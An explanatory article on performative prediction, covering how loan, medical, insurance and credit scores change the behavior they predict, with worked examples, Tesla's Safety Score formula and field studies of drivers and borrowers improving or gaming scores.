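# Systems that reshape the behavior of the people they score

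## How a score can change the outcome it predicts

Lenders score loan applicants for the risk of default, car insurers score drivers for the risk of a crash, and courts score defendants for the risk of a new arrest. A scoring system, or scorer, is the model that produces the scores together with the organization that uses them, and the outcome is the event a score predicts. Scores often change the outcomes they predict, because the person scored, or somebody with power over that person, acts on the score before the outcome arrives. Standard statistical theory assumes that predictions have no such effect, just as a weather forecast has no effect on the rain. Researchers use the term performative prediction for a prediction that changes its own outcome once someone publishes or uses it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the word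 "performative" to the philosophy of language, where to say "I promise" is to perform the act of promising.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), the paper that founded the field within machine learning, describes the usual example, a bank whose model rates a loan applicant as likely to default. The bank charges a higher interest rate to cover the risk, which makes the loan harder to repay and default more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that applicants of a certain type would default 10 percent of the time at the ordinary interest rate. The model predicts 15 percent, and the higher interest rate the bank charges for that risk raises their defaults to 15 percent. The model now looks accurate in the bank's records, but the bank cannot tell from those records how much of the risk was already there and how much its own pricing added.

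### Three channels

A score can change the outcome it predicts by changing a person's circumstances. An interest rate based on a score changes what a loan applicant has to pay, and other decisions based on scores change where people live or what treatment they get. These changes affect the outcome even if the person doesn't know that a score exists.

People who know about the score may respond to it directly. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe bank customers who change their payment patterns to ones the model rewards, which breaks the correlations the model learned from older data. A borrower who starts paying her bills early may have become a safer borrower or may only look like one. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a hospital patient who exaggerates symptoms at discharge because patients with high risk scores receive extra follow-up care. Kehrenberg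 and colleagues note that a bank could in principle account for the effect of its interest rates by predicting default at each possible rate, but it has no such simple correction for customers who adapt to the model.

A score also changes who remains in the scored population. A bank learns whether people repay only when it lends to them. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 100 of whom would default, and the bank rejects the 200 with the worst scores, 60 of whom would have defaulted. Of the 800 who receive loans, 40 default. The default rate in the bank's data is now 5 percent instead of 10, although no borrower has behaved differently, and the data used to train the next model will not show that 140 of the rejected applicants would have repaid. Fybish and Susnjak warn that when this repeats over several rounds of training, a group can shrink in the data until it disappears.

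One price rise can work through all of these channels at once. It strains one borrower's budget, prompts another to clean up her credit file and leads a third to go to a rival lender.

### Predictions that fulfill or negate themselves

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. According to the handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), he meant a false belief that leads people to act in a way that makes it true, and his example was an imaginary run on a bank. The literature on performative prediction uses the phrase more loosely. A prediction is self-fulfilling if it makes the predicted outcome more likely, whether or not it was false to begin with, and self-negating if it makes that outcome less likely.

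Fybish and Susnjak give hospital examples of a prediction that helps cause its outcome and one that helps prevent it. A model that predicts death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment from a patient with a poor prognosis, who then dies. A model that predicts readmission can lead the hospital to arrange follow-up care for a high-risk patient, who then stays out of the hospital. The two models may use the same arithmetic, but the hospital responds differently to a high score.

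Self-negating predictions raise doubt about whether anyone can forecast social events correctly. Oskar Morgenstern, an economist who later helped found game theory, argued in 1928 that economic forecasters could not, because people would respond to an authoritative forecast in ways that made it wrong. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) gave a formal reply in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon published a similar one about election polls the same year. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, retell the argument for a single number between 0 and 1, such as a candidate's share of the vote. Every published forecast leads to some outcome, and the forecast comes true if the two are equal.

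Even when a forecast changes the outcome, at least one possible forecast will come true if both range from 0 to 1 and the outcome changes without jumps as the forecast rises. On a graph of outcome against forecast, the two are equal along the diagonal. The curve of outcomes starts on or above the diagonal, because a forecast of 0 can't lead to an outcome below 0, and ends on or below it, because a forecast of 1 can't lead to an outcome above 1. The curve must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true. For example, a traffic service might announce what share of drivers will use a bridge. If 80 percent would use it after a forecast of zero, and that share falls by 6 points for every 10 points in the forecast, then 32 percent will use it after a forecast of 80 percent, and 50 percent will use it after a forecast of 50 percent.

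The proof requires only that the outcome be bounded and respond continuously to the forecast, but it shows only that a correct forecast exists. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that the forecaster may never find it, because that would require knowing the whole response, including how far the public believes the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that in a model of market exchange under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg himself later qualified the result in *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986), saying that it holds "conceptually" and in most cases.

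Continuity is the assumption that matters most for scoring systems. Some authors think it is so unrealistic for social behavior that the theorem hardly ever applies, a criticism that *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) traces to Henshel. Organizations that use scores tend to act at cutoffs, where a tiny change in the score changes the decision. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) mentions school counselors who give extra attention to students below a fixed predicted chance of success. Perdomo also showed that the forecaster can avoid the problem by randomizing. Imagine an event whose probability ends up one percentage point above any forecast of 50 percent or less, and one point below any higher forecast. No single forecast is correct, but a forecaster who picks at random between 50 percent and slightly more is right on average. Perdomo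 proved that a learning algorithm can efficiently find such predictors from data without assuming continuity.

### The distribution map and the retraining theorem

Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon considered a single forecast for a whole market or electorate. A scorer issues a separate number for each person, from a model that seldom fits everybody. Perdomo and colleagues built their framework for that case. In it, θ stands for the parameters of a model, such as the weights it puts on income and past arrears. The distribution map, D, assigns to each θ the data that would result from deploying that model, features and outcomes together. Ordinary machine learning is the special case in which D(θ) is the same for every θ. Under this map, the same model always produces the same data, whatever the organization deployed before it. That simplification is hard to reconcile with a credit record that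 takes years to repair, because the effects of an earlier model can persist after it is replaced.

The performative risk of a model is its average error on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z distributed according to D(θ)

Here z is one person's features and outcome, and ℓ is the loss, a measure of error such as the squared difference between prediction and outcome. The parameters affect the loss in two ways, through the predictions and through the data. A scorer can therefore reduce its error by learning, which fits the predictions to people as they are, or by steering, which changes people so that they are easier to predict.

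A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that this one produces. The optimal and stable models are usually different, but they are the same when models have no influence on the data.

Stable models matter because of retraining, the ordinary way of coping with data that shift. The organization collects the data that arose under the current model, fits the best model to them, deploys it and starts again. If the process settles, it settles on a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it converges, and that there is only one stable model for it to reach, whenever

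ε < γ/β

The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data shift per unit of change in the model's parameters. Perdomo and colleagues measure this shift by the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into another by moving probability. (A related measure, performative power, is the largest average change a scorer could cause in people by changing its model.) Strong convexity, γ, describes how sharply the loss curves upward around its lowest point. When γ is large, the loss rises steeply away from the best parameters, so a change in the data moves them less. Smoothness, β, limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data change. When β is larger, the same shift in the data can affect the model more.

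Changing the model by one unit shifts the data by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. If the loss has curvature γ, its lowest point then moves by at most εβ/γ. When that ratio is below one, each round of retraining moves the model less than the round before. At a ratio of one half, ten rounds reduce the distance to the stable model about a thousandfold.

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail if any part of the condition is not met. In their simplest example, a model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below a cutoff of one half and 0 otherwise. With retraining, the prediction alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable model exists.

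Later work has relaxed the conditions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends convergence to any algorithm that learns as data arrive and whose regret, its accumulated extra loss compared with the best fixed model in hindsight, grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers predictions that strongly influence outcomes, using the example of a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes those with high predictions. Average watch time is the sum of a stable signal, such as the video's quality, and some multiple of the platform's prediction. If the multiple is 2, predictions grow without limit under plain retraining, because each new prediction is twice the previous one plus the signal. With a large enough penalty on big predictions, retraining converges to a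 scaled copy of the signal and so ranks the videos correctly, but the predictions can still be far from actual watch times. With a multiple of 2 and a penalty of 4, Hardt's formula gives final predictions of one third of the signal, while actual watch time is five thirds of it.

### A worked example

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the gap between stable and optimal models with a biased coin, and the same algebra applies to loans. In the loan version, there are two groups of borrowers of equal size. Without a model's influence, 62 percent of group A and 38 percent of group B would default (unrealistic rates, but they keep the arithmetic symmetrical). The model has a single parameter, θ, and predicts a default rate of 50 percent plus θ for group A and 50 percent minus θ for group B. The lender prices loans according to these predictions, and each percentage point of θ raises group A's default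 rate by a quarter of a point and lowers group B's by the same amount.

| Model | θ (points) | Group A: predicted / actual | Group B: predicted / actual | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, from historical data | 12 | 62% / 65% | 38% / 35% | 0.2284 |
| After one retraining | 15 | 65% / 65.75% | 35% / 34.25% | 0.2253 |
| Stable | 16 | 66% / 66% | 34% / 34% | 0.2244 |
| Optimal | 24 | 74% / 68% | 26% / 32% | 0.2212 |

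For squared error in this example, γ and β both equal 2, so the theorem requires ε to be below 1. Here ε is 0.25, and each retraining closes three quarters of the remaining gap to the stable value. The stable value is 0.12/(1 − 0.25) = 0.16, and the optimal value is 0.12/(1 − 2 × 0.25) = 0.24.

The optimal model is wrong by six points about both groups but still has a smaller overall error than the stable model. Its exaggeration adds 0.0036 to the error, but the exaggerated prices push default rates further from 50 percent, which makes each loan's outcome easier to predict and reduces the error by 0.0068. A lender that only retrains will never stay at the optimal model, because the best fit to the data it produces is a θ of 18 points, and further rounds lead back to 16. The model is optimal only in terms of the lender's error, and more people in group A default under it than under the stable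 model.

### Why a stable model can look correct and be a poor choice

The stable model has no visible fault in the lender's records. It predicts that 66 percent of borrowers will default, 66 percent do, and refitting it changes nothing. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare the situation to an echo chamber, in which nothing one hears challenges what one already believes. The lender can check stability with data it already has. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that checking optimality would require knowing how every other model performs on the data that model would produce, and the lender has deployed only this one.

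Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L limits how fast the loss changes as the data change, ε measures how strongly the model influences the data, and γ is the loss's minimum curvature. The models are therefore close when influence is weak and curvature is high. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, showed that this bound can be uninformative. They constructed a problem in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk for any ε between γ/(2β) and γ/β, where β limits how fast the loss's gradient changes as the data change. With γ and β equal to 1 and ε equal to 0.75, the risk is −θ²/4, and each round of retraining shrinks θ by a quarter, moving it toward zero, where the risk is highest.

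Perdomo's example of the randomizing forecaster uses ordinary squared error, so it is harder to dismiss as a curiosity than the previous case, which used a loss function chosen for the purpose. The forecaster stays near 50 percent and the event happens about half the time, so the forecasts match the frequencies but explain none of the variation. The error is about 0.25. A flat forecast of 0 would bring the event down to 1 percent, and a flat forecast of 1 would bring it up to 99 percent. Either would reduce the error to 0.01. If the event is a default, almost no borrowers would default under the first forecast and almost all would under the second, even though the error is the same.

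A model can also do harm while its measured accuracy improves. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical medical center that wants to give less palliative radiotherapy to patients near the end of life, so it reserves the treatment for those with the longest predicted survival. The model predicts survival from tumor growth, so patients with fast-growing tumors lose the treatment, even though their tumors respond better to radiation. These patients now die sooner than before, which widens the survival gap between the two groups, and the model separates short survivors from long ones at least as well as it did on the old records. In simulations with moderate treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues also found that a model could cause harm and still have good accuracy.

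They also studied a simplified setting with one yes-or-no feature and an old policy of treating everyone or no one. They proved that, in this setting, a model whose predicted rates match the actual rates both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions, because using it has not changed outcomes. The readmission model's high-risk predictions, by contrast, fail because the follow-up care works. A hospital that monitored only accuracy could keep the radiotherapy model and scrap the readmission model.

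## Improving or gaming: driver scores in car insurance

Some car insurers score their customers' driving and want the score to influence how they drive. According to *Safety Score*, Tesla's public guide to the score it uses in its insurance business, the score should "encourage safer driving" as well as estimate the chance of a crash. Drivers who know what a score rewards can drive more safely or look for an easier way to raise the number. Claims records help distinguish these responses because an insurer learns about a customer's crashes even when it isn't tracking her driving.

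### How usage-based insurance works

Traditional insurers set prices from facts such as a customer's age, address, car and accident record. Usage-based insurance adds data on how the customer drives. *A Randomized Field Trial of Smartphone-Based Feedback Designed to Encourage Safe Driving* (Ebert, McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical American program. Nearly one driver in five had joined a program of this kind by 2023. For three to six months, a phone app records speeding, hard braking, rapid acceleration and handheld phone use, and often also cornering or mileage. It shows the customer a score for each behavior and an overall score. At the end, the insurer usually offers a discount on the next policy, with larger discounts for safer drivers, though very risky drivers may have to pay more.

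Jin and Vasserman's *Buying Data from Consumers* (2021) studied an earlier program in which new customers of a major U.S. insurer could plug a device into their cars. Those who agreed got an average of 4.6 percent off their first six months. The device recorded mileage, night driving, high speed and harsh braking over 100 to 150 days, and beeped when the driver did something that would hurt her score. The insurer then adjusted her price for all later periods. The average adjustment was a discount of about 7 percent. The insurer told customers which behaviors counted and how large the discounts could be, but not how it calculated a discount from those behaviors.

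Tesla's cars collect the data themselves, and the tracking continues for as long as the customer keeps the policy. Tesla assumes a score of 90 for new customers, then adjusts the premium each month based on the average score over the previous 30 days and the miles driven. In an example of early prices that Electrek published, a driver with a score of 88 paid $130 a month and a driver with a score of 95 paid $97.

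### A model of the driver's choice

Strategic classification is the standard model of how people respond to a scorer whose rule they know. A person has features x, which are the things the scorer measures. She can change them to x′ at a cost c(x, x′), which covers money, time and effort. If f(x) is what her score is worth to her, in the same units as the cost, she chooses

x* = argmax over x′ of [f(x′) − c(x, x′)]

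She therefore changes her features only if some change satisfies f(x′) − f(x) > c(x, x′), meaning that the gain from a better score exceeds the cost of the change. Perdomo and colleagues treat this as a special case of performative prediction. In this case, the distribution map gives the data that result once everyone has made this choice.

The formula has no term for crashes. Improvement means making the outcome better in response to a score, and gaming means changing what the score measures without changing the outcome it stands for. The driver in the model doesn't care whether she improves or games the score. At the prices Electrek published, going from 88 to 95 would save her $33 a month. Suppose she could get there by keeping more distance from the car ahead, which she finds as unpleasant as losing $20 a month, or by using a trick, which she finds as unpleasant as losing $10 a month.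 The trick would leave her $23 a month better off, and the safer driving only $13. If she uses the trick, the insurer collects $33 less a month from someone who is as likely to crash as before.

An insurer can make improvement the better choice by scoring things that are hard to change without driving more safely. It can also keep its formula secret, which makes tricks harder to find but leaves honest drivers less sure what to work on. Drivers who improve still bear the cost c, which is part of what researchers call the social burden of a scoring system.

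### Claims during and after monitoring

Jin and Vasserman had records on more than one million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016. They compared each monitored driver's claims during the first six months with the same driver's claims afterward, and subtracted the change over the same months among drivers without the device. A simple comparison of monitored drivers with everyone else would have been misleading, because safer drivers were more likely to accept monitoring.

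Monitored drivers filed about 9 fewer claims per 1,000 drivers in the monitored period than they did later, a difference of 23 percent. Because the average device recorded only 142 days of driving, scaling the effect up to a full six months of monitoring gives a reduction of about 30 percent.

During that first period the monitored drivers also filed 14 fewer claims per 1,000 than unmonitored drivers with similar records. The incentive to drive carefully accounts for 9 of those 14, or 64 percent. The rest of the difference arose because the people who signed up were already safer drivers.

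When monitoring ended, claims went back up. Over the next six months, the drivers who had completed the program still had 22 percent fewer claims than those who had declined it. Their scores also still predicted who would crash. The best-scoring fifth had 60 percent fewer claims than the drivers who had declined, and the worst-scoring fifth had 40 percent more.

Whether these drivers improved or gamed the score depends on which months one counts. They improved while the device was in the car, when they had fewer crashes. But the insurer used the score to set prices for later years, when the same people drove less carefully, so the score made them look safer than they were in those years. This need not be much of a problem for the insurer. If everyone drives about 30 percent more safely under monitoring, the safest drivers still get the best scores, and the insurer can set its prices to account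 for the later increase in risk. Jin and Vasserman found that the size of the effect did not differ systematically between the types of driver they could distinguish.

They urge caution about the 30 percent because their method cannot separate the effect of the discount from the effect of being watched. They also note that it measures the change among volunteers, who may find it easier than non-volunteers to drive more safely.

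### A randomized trial

Ebert and colleagues, at the University of Pennsylvania, dealt with both problems by recruiting drivers through social media and assigning them to groups at random. An app recorded the driving of all 1,449 participants for six weeks before the experiment, 12 weeks during it and six weeks after. The control group got no feedback. A second group received a weekly text message with scores for speeding, braking, acceleration and phone use, much as an insurance customer would. The researchers told drivers in a third group to work on their lowest-scoring behavior and set them a weekly goal for it. Drivers in a fourth group chose their own behavior and goal. Members of the three feedback groups could earn up to $100 depending on how safely they drove overall.

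| During the 12 weeks | Control | Standard feedback | Assigned goal | Chosen goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall safety score (0–100) | 76.2 | 78.8 | 79.4 | 79.4 |
| Speeding, minutes per hour | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Hard brakes per 100 miles | 9.7 | 7.8 | 8.2 | 7.7 |
| Rapid accelerations per 100 miles | 11.5 | 9.2 | 8.6 | 9.7 |
| Handheld phone use, minutes per hour | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

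Compared with the control group, the feedback groups reduced speeding by 11 to 13 percent, hard braking by 16 to 21 percent and rapid acceleration by 16 to 25 percent. The differences among the three feedback groups were too small to distinguish from chance. The app also recorded the control group, so being watched cannot explain the reductions.

Phone use did not change. Ebert and colleagues blame how the app scored it. Before the experiment, participants held their phones for 6.3 percent of their driving time and got an average phone score of about 93, while they sped for only 4 percent of the time and got a speeding score of 71. A driver seeing these scores would conclude that her phone habits were fine. Only 4 percent of the assigned-goal group started with phone use as their goal, and only about a quarter of all participants who got feedback tried to improve it. The researchers recommend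 putting the scores on a common scale before showing them to drivers.

That explanation was proposed after the results were known, and drivers may also find it harder to give up their phones than hard braking. But drivers cut back in earlier trials that offered feedback and rewards based on phone use alone, which suggests that they can change the habit when a program draws attention to it. If Ebert and colleagues are right, drivers responded to the numbers on the screen rather than the dangers they represented. The strategic classification model allows for this because f is the score, not the risk.

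In the six weeks after the feedback and rewards stopped, the overall safety scores of all three groups stayed about three points above the control group's. Some differences in individual behaviors were no longer statistically significant, though most of the averages had barely changed. The standard-feedback group, for instance, braked hard 7.5 times per 100 miles, compared with 9.2 in the control group.

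Ebert and colleagues take this as some reassurance for insurers who worry that customers behave well only while being rated. It does not contradict the rise in claims that Jin and Vasserman found. The app was still recording during the follow-up, and participants received $5 a week to keep it running, whereas the insurer's customers no longer had a device in the car. Six weeks is also a short time for old habits to return.

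The trial measured driving habits, not claims. About 5 percent of each group reported a crash during the study, too few to show whether the feedback prevented any. Hard braking and speeding predict crashes, but a driver can brake hard less often without becoming safer. The trial is therefore strong evidence that feedback and rewards change behavior, but the evidence that monitoring reduces crashes comes mainly from the claims data.

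The money seems to have mattered less than one might expect. On average, participants in the feedback groups earned only $2.67 more than the control group would have earned under the same rules. Still, two thirds of the feedback participants called the chance to earn money very or extremely helpful.

### What the tracking is worth

Jin and Vasserman estimate from customers' choices that the average driver would need to gain $93, about 12 percent of a year's premium, to accept monitoring, though safer drivers minded it less. The $93 covers any loss of privacy, the effort of driving carefully and the bother of deciding.

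They also estimate that the program produced a net gain of $13.30 per driver per year. Customers gained $11.60 and the insurer $7.90, while its competitors lost $6.20. The net gain is much smaller than $93 because it is averaged over all drivers in the market, most of whom declined monitoring and so neither gained nor lost much. Without the safer driving, the net gain would have been $4.80, so safer driving accounts for 64 percent of the gain, which happens to match its share of the gap in claims. The calculation assumes that the program did not change prices for unmonitored drivers, which was true when the insurer introduced it.

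The legal scholar Omri Ben-Shahar makes a broader case for these programs in *Privacy Protection, At What Cost?* (2023). California prohibits the technology and other states limit it, largely to protect privacy. Ben-Shahar weighs privacy against the lives lost because fewer people drive under monitoring. According to InsuranceNewsNet's summary, he concludes that the social benefits "dramatically outweigh" the costs. Jin and Vasserman's estimate leaves out most of what concerns him, because it counts gains to drivers and insurers but not the full harm to people those drivers might have hit.

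If the aim is to save lives, the rise in claims after monitoring is a reason to track drivers for longer than six months. Continuous tracking would presumably prevent more crashes, but it would also reduce drivers' privacy more, especially without limits on the sale of driving data. The 30 percent reduction was found among volunteers, so it would probably be smaller if a state monitored all its drivers.

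### Tesla's published formula

Tesla tells its customers exactly how it computes their scores. In version 2.2, which it introduced in 2025 and describes in Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions*, the formula first predicts collisions per million miles. For a driver whose only fault is hard braking, it reduces to

Predicted collisions = 0.572 × 1.236^H

Score = 122.15 − 38.73 × predicted collisions

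H is the percentage of braking that is hard. Tesla calculates it by dividing the time a car spends slowing at more than 0.3 g (a loss of 6.7 miles per hour in one second) by the time it spends slowing at more than 0.1 g. Each extra percentage point raises the predicted collision rate by about 24 percent. The formula has similar terms for sharp turns, following too closely, speeding, late-night driving, driving without a seat belt, and ignoring warnings until the car switches off its self-driving system.

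Because H is a share, a driver can reduce it by braking hard less often or by braking gently more often. Suppose that on one day she brakes for 300 seconds in total, 6 of them hard:

| | Hard braking | All braking | H | Score for the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As driven | 6 seconds | 300 seconds | 2% | 88.3 |
| She brakes earlier and avoids half the hard braking | 3 seconds | 300 seconds | 1% | 94.8 |
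| She adds five minutes of gentle braking | 6 seconds | 600 seconds | 1% | 94.8 |

The second row shows improvement and the third shows gaming, but both earn the same score. In the third row, the formula predicts 19 percent fewer collisions per mile even though she made no fewer hard stops. She also drove farther to do the extra braking, which gave her more chances to crash.

One such day has little effect on her premium. If it accounts for a thirtieth of her monthly miles, it adds about 0.2 points to her average. To gain the full 6.5 points she would have to do this every day, and Tesla would charge her for the extra miles.

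*Tesla Drivers Say They Can Easily Cheat Tesla’s Safety Score*, published by Vice, describes a YouTuber who circled his neighborhood, repeatedly speeding up and then braking as gently as he could, until he had canceled out a hard stop's effect on his score. Other owners reported that restarting the car's computer before the end of a trip erased that trip from the score.

### Yellow lights and other side effects

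Tesla launched its Safety Score in 2021, when a high score could get an owner early access to the company's self-driving software. That reward may have attracted drivers who were unusually determined to raise their scores. Vice quotes a driver who said he was raising his score by, among other things, not braking when a cyclist ran a red light. In Teslarati's *Tesla’s ‘Safety Score’ Beta needs broader terms for factoring your score*, another owner says she lost points for braking hard at two yellow lights but none for speeding up to get through a third, which felt more dangerous to her. The first version did not count speeding, and InsideEVs described a drive in which a tester could ignore red lights without losing points.

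Tesla later changed the rules. Version 2.0 added terms for speeding and seat belts, and it stopped counting hard braking when the car detects a yellow light. Drive Tesla Canada notes that drivers had often criticized the old rule for encouraging people to drive through yellow lights. The exemption works only in cars with newer computers, and drivers still lose points for braking hard at a yellow light that the cameras miss. Version 2.2 dropped forward-collision warnings from the formula. Drivers could not avoid false warnings by driving better, and Electrek reports that many owners had complained that such warnings raised their premiums, and that some had filed a class action.

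Such stories show that drivers can game the score, but they come from enthusiasts who post about it online, so they are weak evidence of how many people do. CleanTechnica's *I'd Bet Tesla's "Safety Score" Has Increased Safe Driving Significantly* (2021) takes the opposite view of the same period, though its evidence is no stronger and it repeats a secondhand report of someone who ran a stop sign to avoid braking.

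Changes in Tesla's formula suggest that drivers rarely padded their records with gentle braking to lower their share of hard braking. One extra percentage point of hard braking raised predicted collisions by 13 percent in an early version, 18 percent in version 2.1, 24 percent in version 2.2 and 26 percent in version 3.0. If many drivers had padded their records, a low share would have become a weaker sign of a safe driver, and its weight should have shrunk as Tesla refitted the formula to newer data. This is only a rough check, because other things could explain the trend. Tesla changed several terms along the way, and leaving out stops at yellow lights probably made hard braking a better sign of danger. The larger weight also makes padding more rewarding. In the early version, halving the share from 2 to 1 percent raised a day's score only from about 96 to 98.

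Some drivers have no practical way to improve or game their score. Under version 2.2, a nurse who does a tenth of her driving between 3 and 4 a.m. would score about 92 even if she drove perfectly. She is unlikely to change jobs to save a few dollars a month, so the score raises her premium without changing how she drives.

### Miles the car drives itself

Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is Tesla software that steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver watches the road. Under version 2.2, Tesla left most of what happened during self-driven miles out of the score. Version 3.0 counts each of those miles as a perfect 100. Tesla North's *Tesla Insurance Update* (2026) reports that Tesla introduced it in April 2026 for new policies in six states. The new score is a weighted average:

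Score = share of miles self-driven × 100 + share driven manually × manual score

A driver with a manual score of 80 who lets the software drive half her miles now gets 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 80 = 90, though her own driving may be no better than before.

One reading is that the rule reflects lower risk. In version 3.0, a score of 100 corresponds to 0.33 predicted collisions per million miles and a score of 80 to 0.68, so the rule treats the software as about half as likely to crash as a driver who scores 80. Another insurer, which has to pay for crashes if it underestimates the risk, seems to have reached a similar figure. *Why One Insurer Is Charging Half Price for Every Mile* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the insurer looked at the crash data and halved its price for miles that a Tesla drives itself. The safety advantage implied by the rule is also smaller than the one Tesla advertises. If the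 software were ten times safer than a driver who scores 80, its rate would be about 0.07, but a score cannot go above 100. *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (Carscoops, 2026) reports on the dispute over that larger claim.

The other reading is that Tesla is using its insurance to promote its software. It sells both, and the rule gives customers a reason to use the software more. The score for manual driving depends on how and when the person drives, but a self-driven mile earns 100 whether it is on an empty highway or a crowded street in the rain. Tesla's simpler driver aids, cruise control and Autosteer, do not earn the 100. Electrek reports that Tesla had earlier offered a discount of up to 10 percent on some coverages to customers who let the software drive at least half their miles. Teslarati considers version 3.0 the clearest link so far between the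 company's driving technology and its insurance.

Both readings can be true at once, since a company can promote a product that does reduce crashes. Switching to the software is an improvement, even though the driver's own skill hasn't changed, if her car would crash less often with the software driving than with her driving on the roads where she would use it. Otherwise, she is gaming the score in a way that the scorer itself has offered her. Comparing average crash rates would not settle which it is, because people may turn the software on mainly where driving is easy. Answering the question would take claims data for the same kinds of trips, with and without the software.

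The rule also reduces the reward for careful manual driving. Under version 2.2, a driver who raised her manual score by ten points also raised the score that set her premium by ten. Under version 3.0, if the software drives half her miles, the same improvement raises it by only five. The smaller increase makes sense as a measure of total risk, since she drives only half the miles, but it gives her less reason to drive them carefully.

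## Credit scores: shaping conduct and setting prices

Credit bureaus keep records on Americans for as long as they borrow, whereas a car insurer's tracking device usually comes out after a few months. Lenders use scores based on those records to decide who gets a loan and at what price. The prospect of better terms gives borrowers a reason to repay, which could prevent some defaults, but charging people with bad scores more could also cause defaults by making their loans harder to repay.

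### What a US credit score counts

The best-known American credit score comes from the company FICO and runs from 300 to 850. A higher number means a lower risk that the borrower will fall at least 90 days behind on a debt over the next two years. FICO doesn't use income or savings to calculate the score. It publishes approximate weights for the average borrower: 35 percent for payment history, 30 percent for amounts owed, 15 percent for the length of the credit history, and 10 percent each for new credit and the mix of credit types.

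Credit scores predict late payment, so a borrower who starts paying on time has improved and not just gamed the score. Other moves raise the score without improving her finances. Much of the "amounts owed" part depends on how much of her credit limit she is using. If she owes $2,000 on a card with a $4,000 limit, she is using 50 percent. If the bank doubles the limit, she is using 25 percent, though her debt is the same. Tesla's share of hard braking can also be lowered by raising the total it is divided by. A borrower could also pay down the card just before the bank reports her balance, or improve her mix of credit by taking out a loan she doesn't need.

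A higher credit limit can also leave a borrower worse off. In *Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards*, Castellanos, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues (2025) estimated that each 100-peso increase in credit limit led cardholders in Mexico to take on 32 pesos more debt. Those already using the largest share of their limits took on 59 pesos more.

Recent changes in American credit scoring affect which of these moves work. In July 2025, the agency that oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac announced that lenders could use VantageScore 4.0, a rival to FICO's scores, for loans they sell to the two companies. VantageScore 4.0 uses up to two years of past balances, so paying down a card for one month should help less. It also counts rent payments that appear in the credit record. In June 2025, FICO had announced scores that include buy-now-pay-later loans,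 the short installment plans that shops offer at checkout. Paying these loans on time can help shoppers with lenders that adopt the new scores, and falling behind can hurt them.

### Showing borrowers their scores

Borrowers can respond to a score only if they know roughly what it is. *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2021) reports an experiment with more than 400,000 people who had student loans from the lender Sallie Mae. A randomly chosen group received quarterly emails saying that they could see their FICO scores on the lender's website, but the emails did not contain the scores. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, one version added a message about how lenders use scores, and another was designed to use social influence.

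People who got the emails made fewer late payments and their scores rose, so at least part of the rise reflects more reliable payment. In a survey, they were also less likely to overestimate their scores, which suggests that some people paid more carefully after learning that their credit was worse than they had thought. But an email from a lender may also remind people to pay their bills.

In a 2018 draft, Homonoff and colleagues also report that the emailed borrowers were more likely to have at least one revolving account, such as a credit card. A card can raise a score by adding to the borrower's record of payments, and it can help in an emergency, but it also makes it easier to run up debt.

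### Loans people take to raise their scores

Some lenders sell credit-builder loans, whose main purpose is to improve the customer's score. The lender typically puts the borrowed money in a locked account, and the customer receives it after making the monthly payments. The loan works like a savings plan for her, but her credit record shows a loan that she repaid.

In *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?* (2022), Burke, Jamison and colleagues studied credit-builder loans among 1,531 interested members of a St. Louis credit union. They encouraged a random part of the group to take the loan and found no average effect on credit scores. Using machine learning to look for differences between borrowers, they found large gains and losses that canceled out. The loan hurt people who already had installment debt, because the extra monthly payment caused some to fall behind on their older loans. Those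 without such debt tended to benefit.

In a working-paper version, Burke and colleagues also report suggestive evidence that the loans made the score worse at predicting default in some cases, as gaming would. But people who took the loan later saw their scores rise compared with people who didn't. Since the loan itself had no average effect, this is probably because borrowers whose credit was already going to improve were more likely to choose it. Other lenders can therefore learn something about a borrower from her decision to take the loan, even if the loan does nothing for her.

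### A formula that allows for manipulation

A lender can also choose its formula with borrowers' reactions in mind. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, developed a method for doing so and tested it in Kenya, where many lenders score people on how they use their phones. Their app imitated such a lender and paid participants it classified as having high incomes. Standard training puts weight on any behavior that predicted income in the past, even if it is easy to fake. Björkegren and colleagues estimated how hard each behavior was to change, then looked for weights that would still predict well after people changed their behavior in response.

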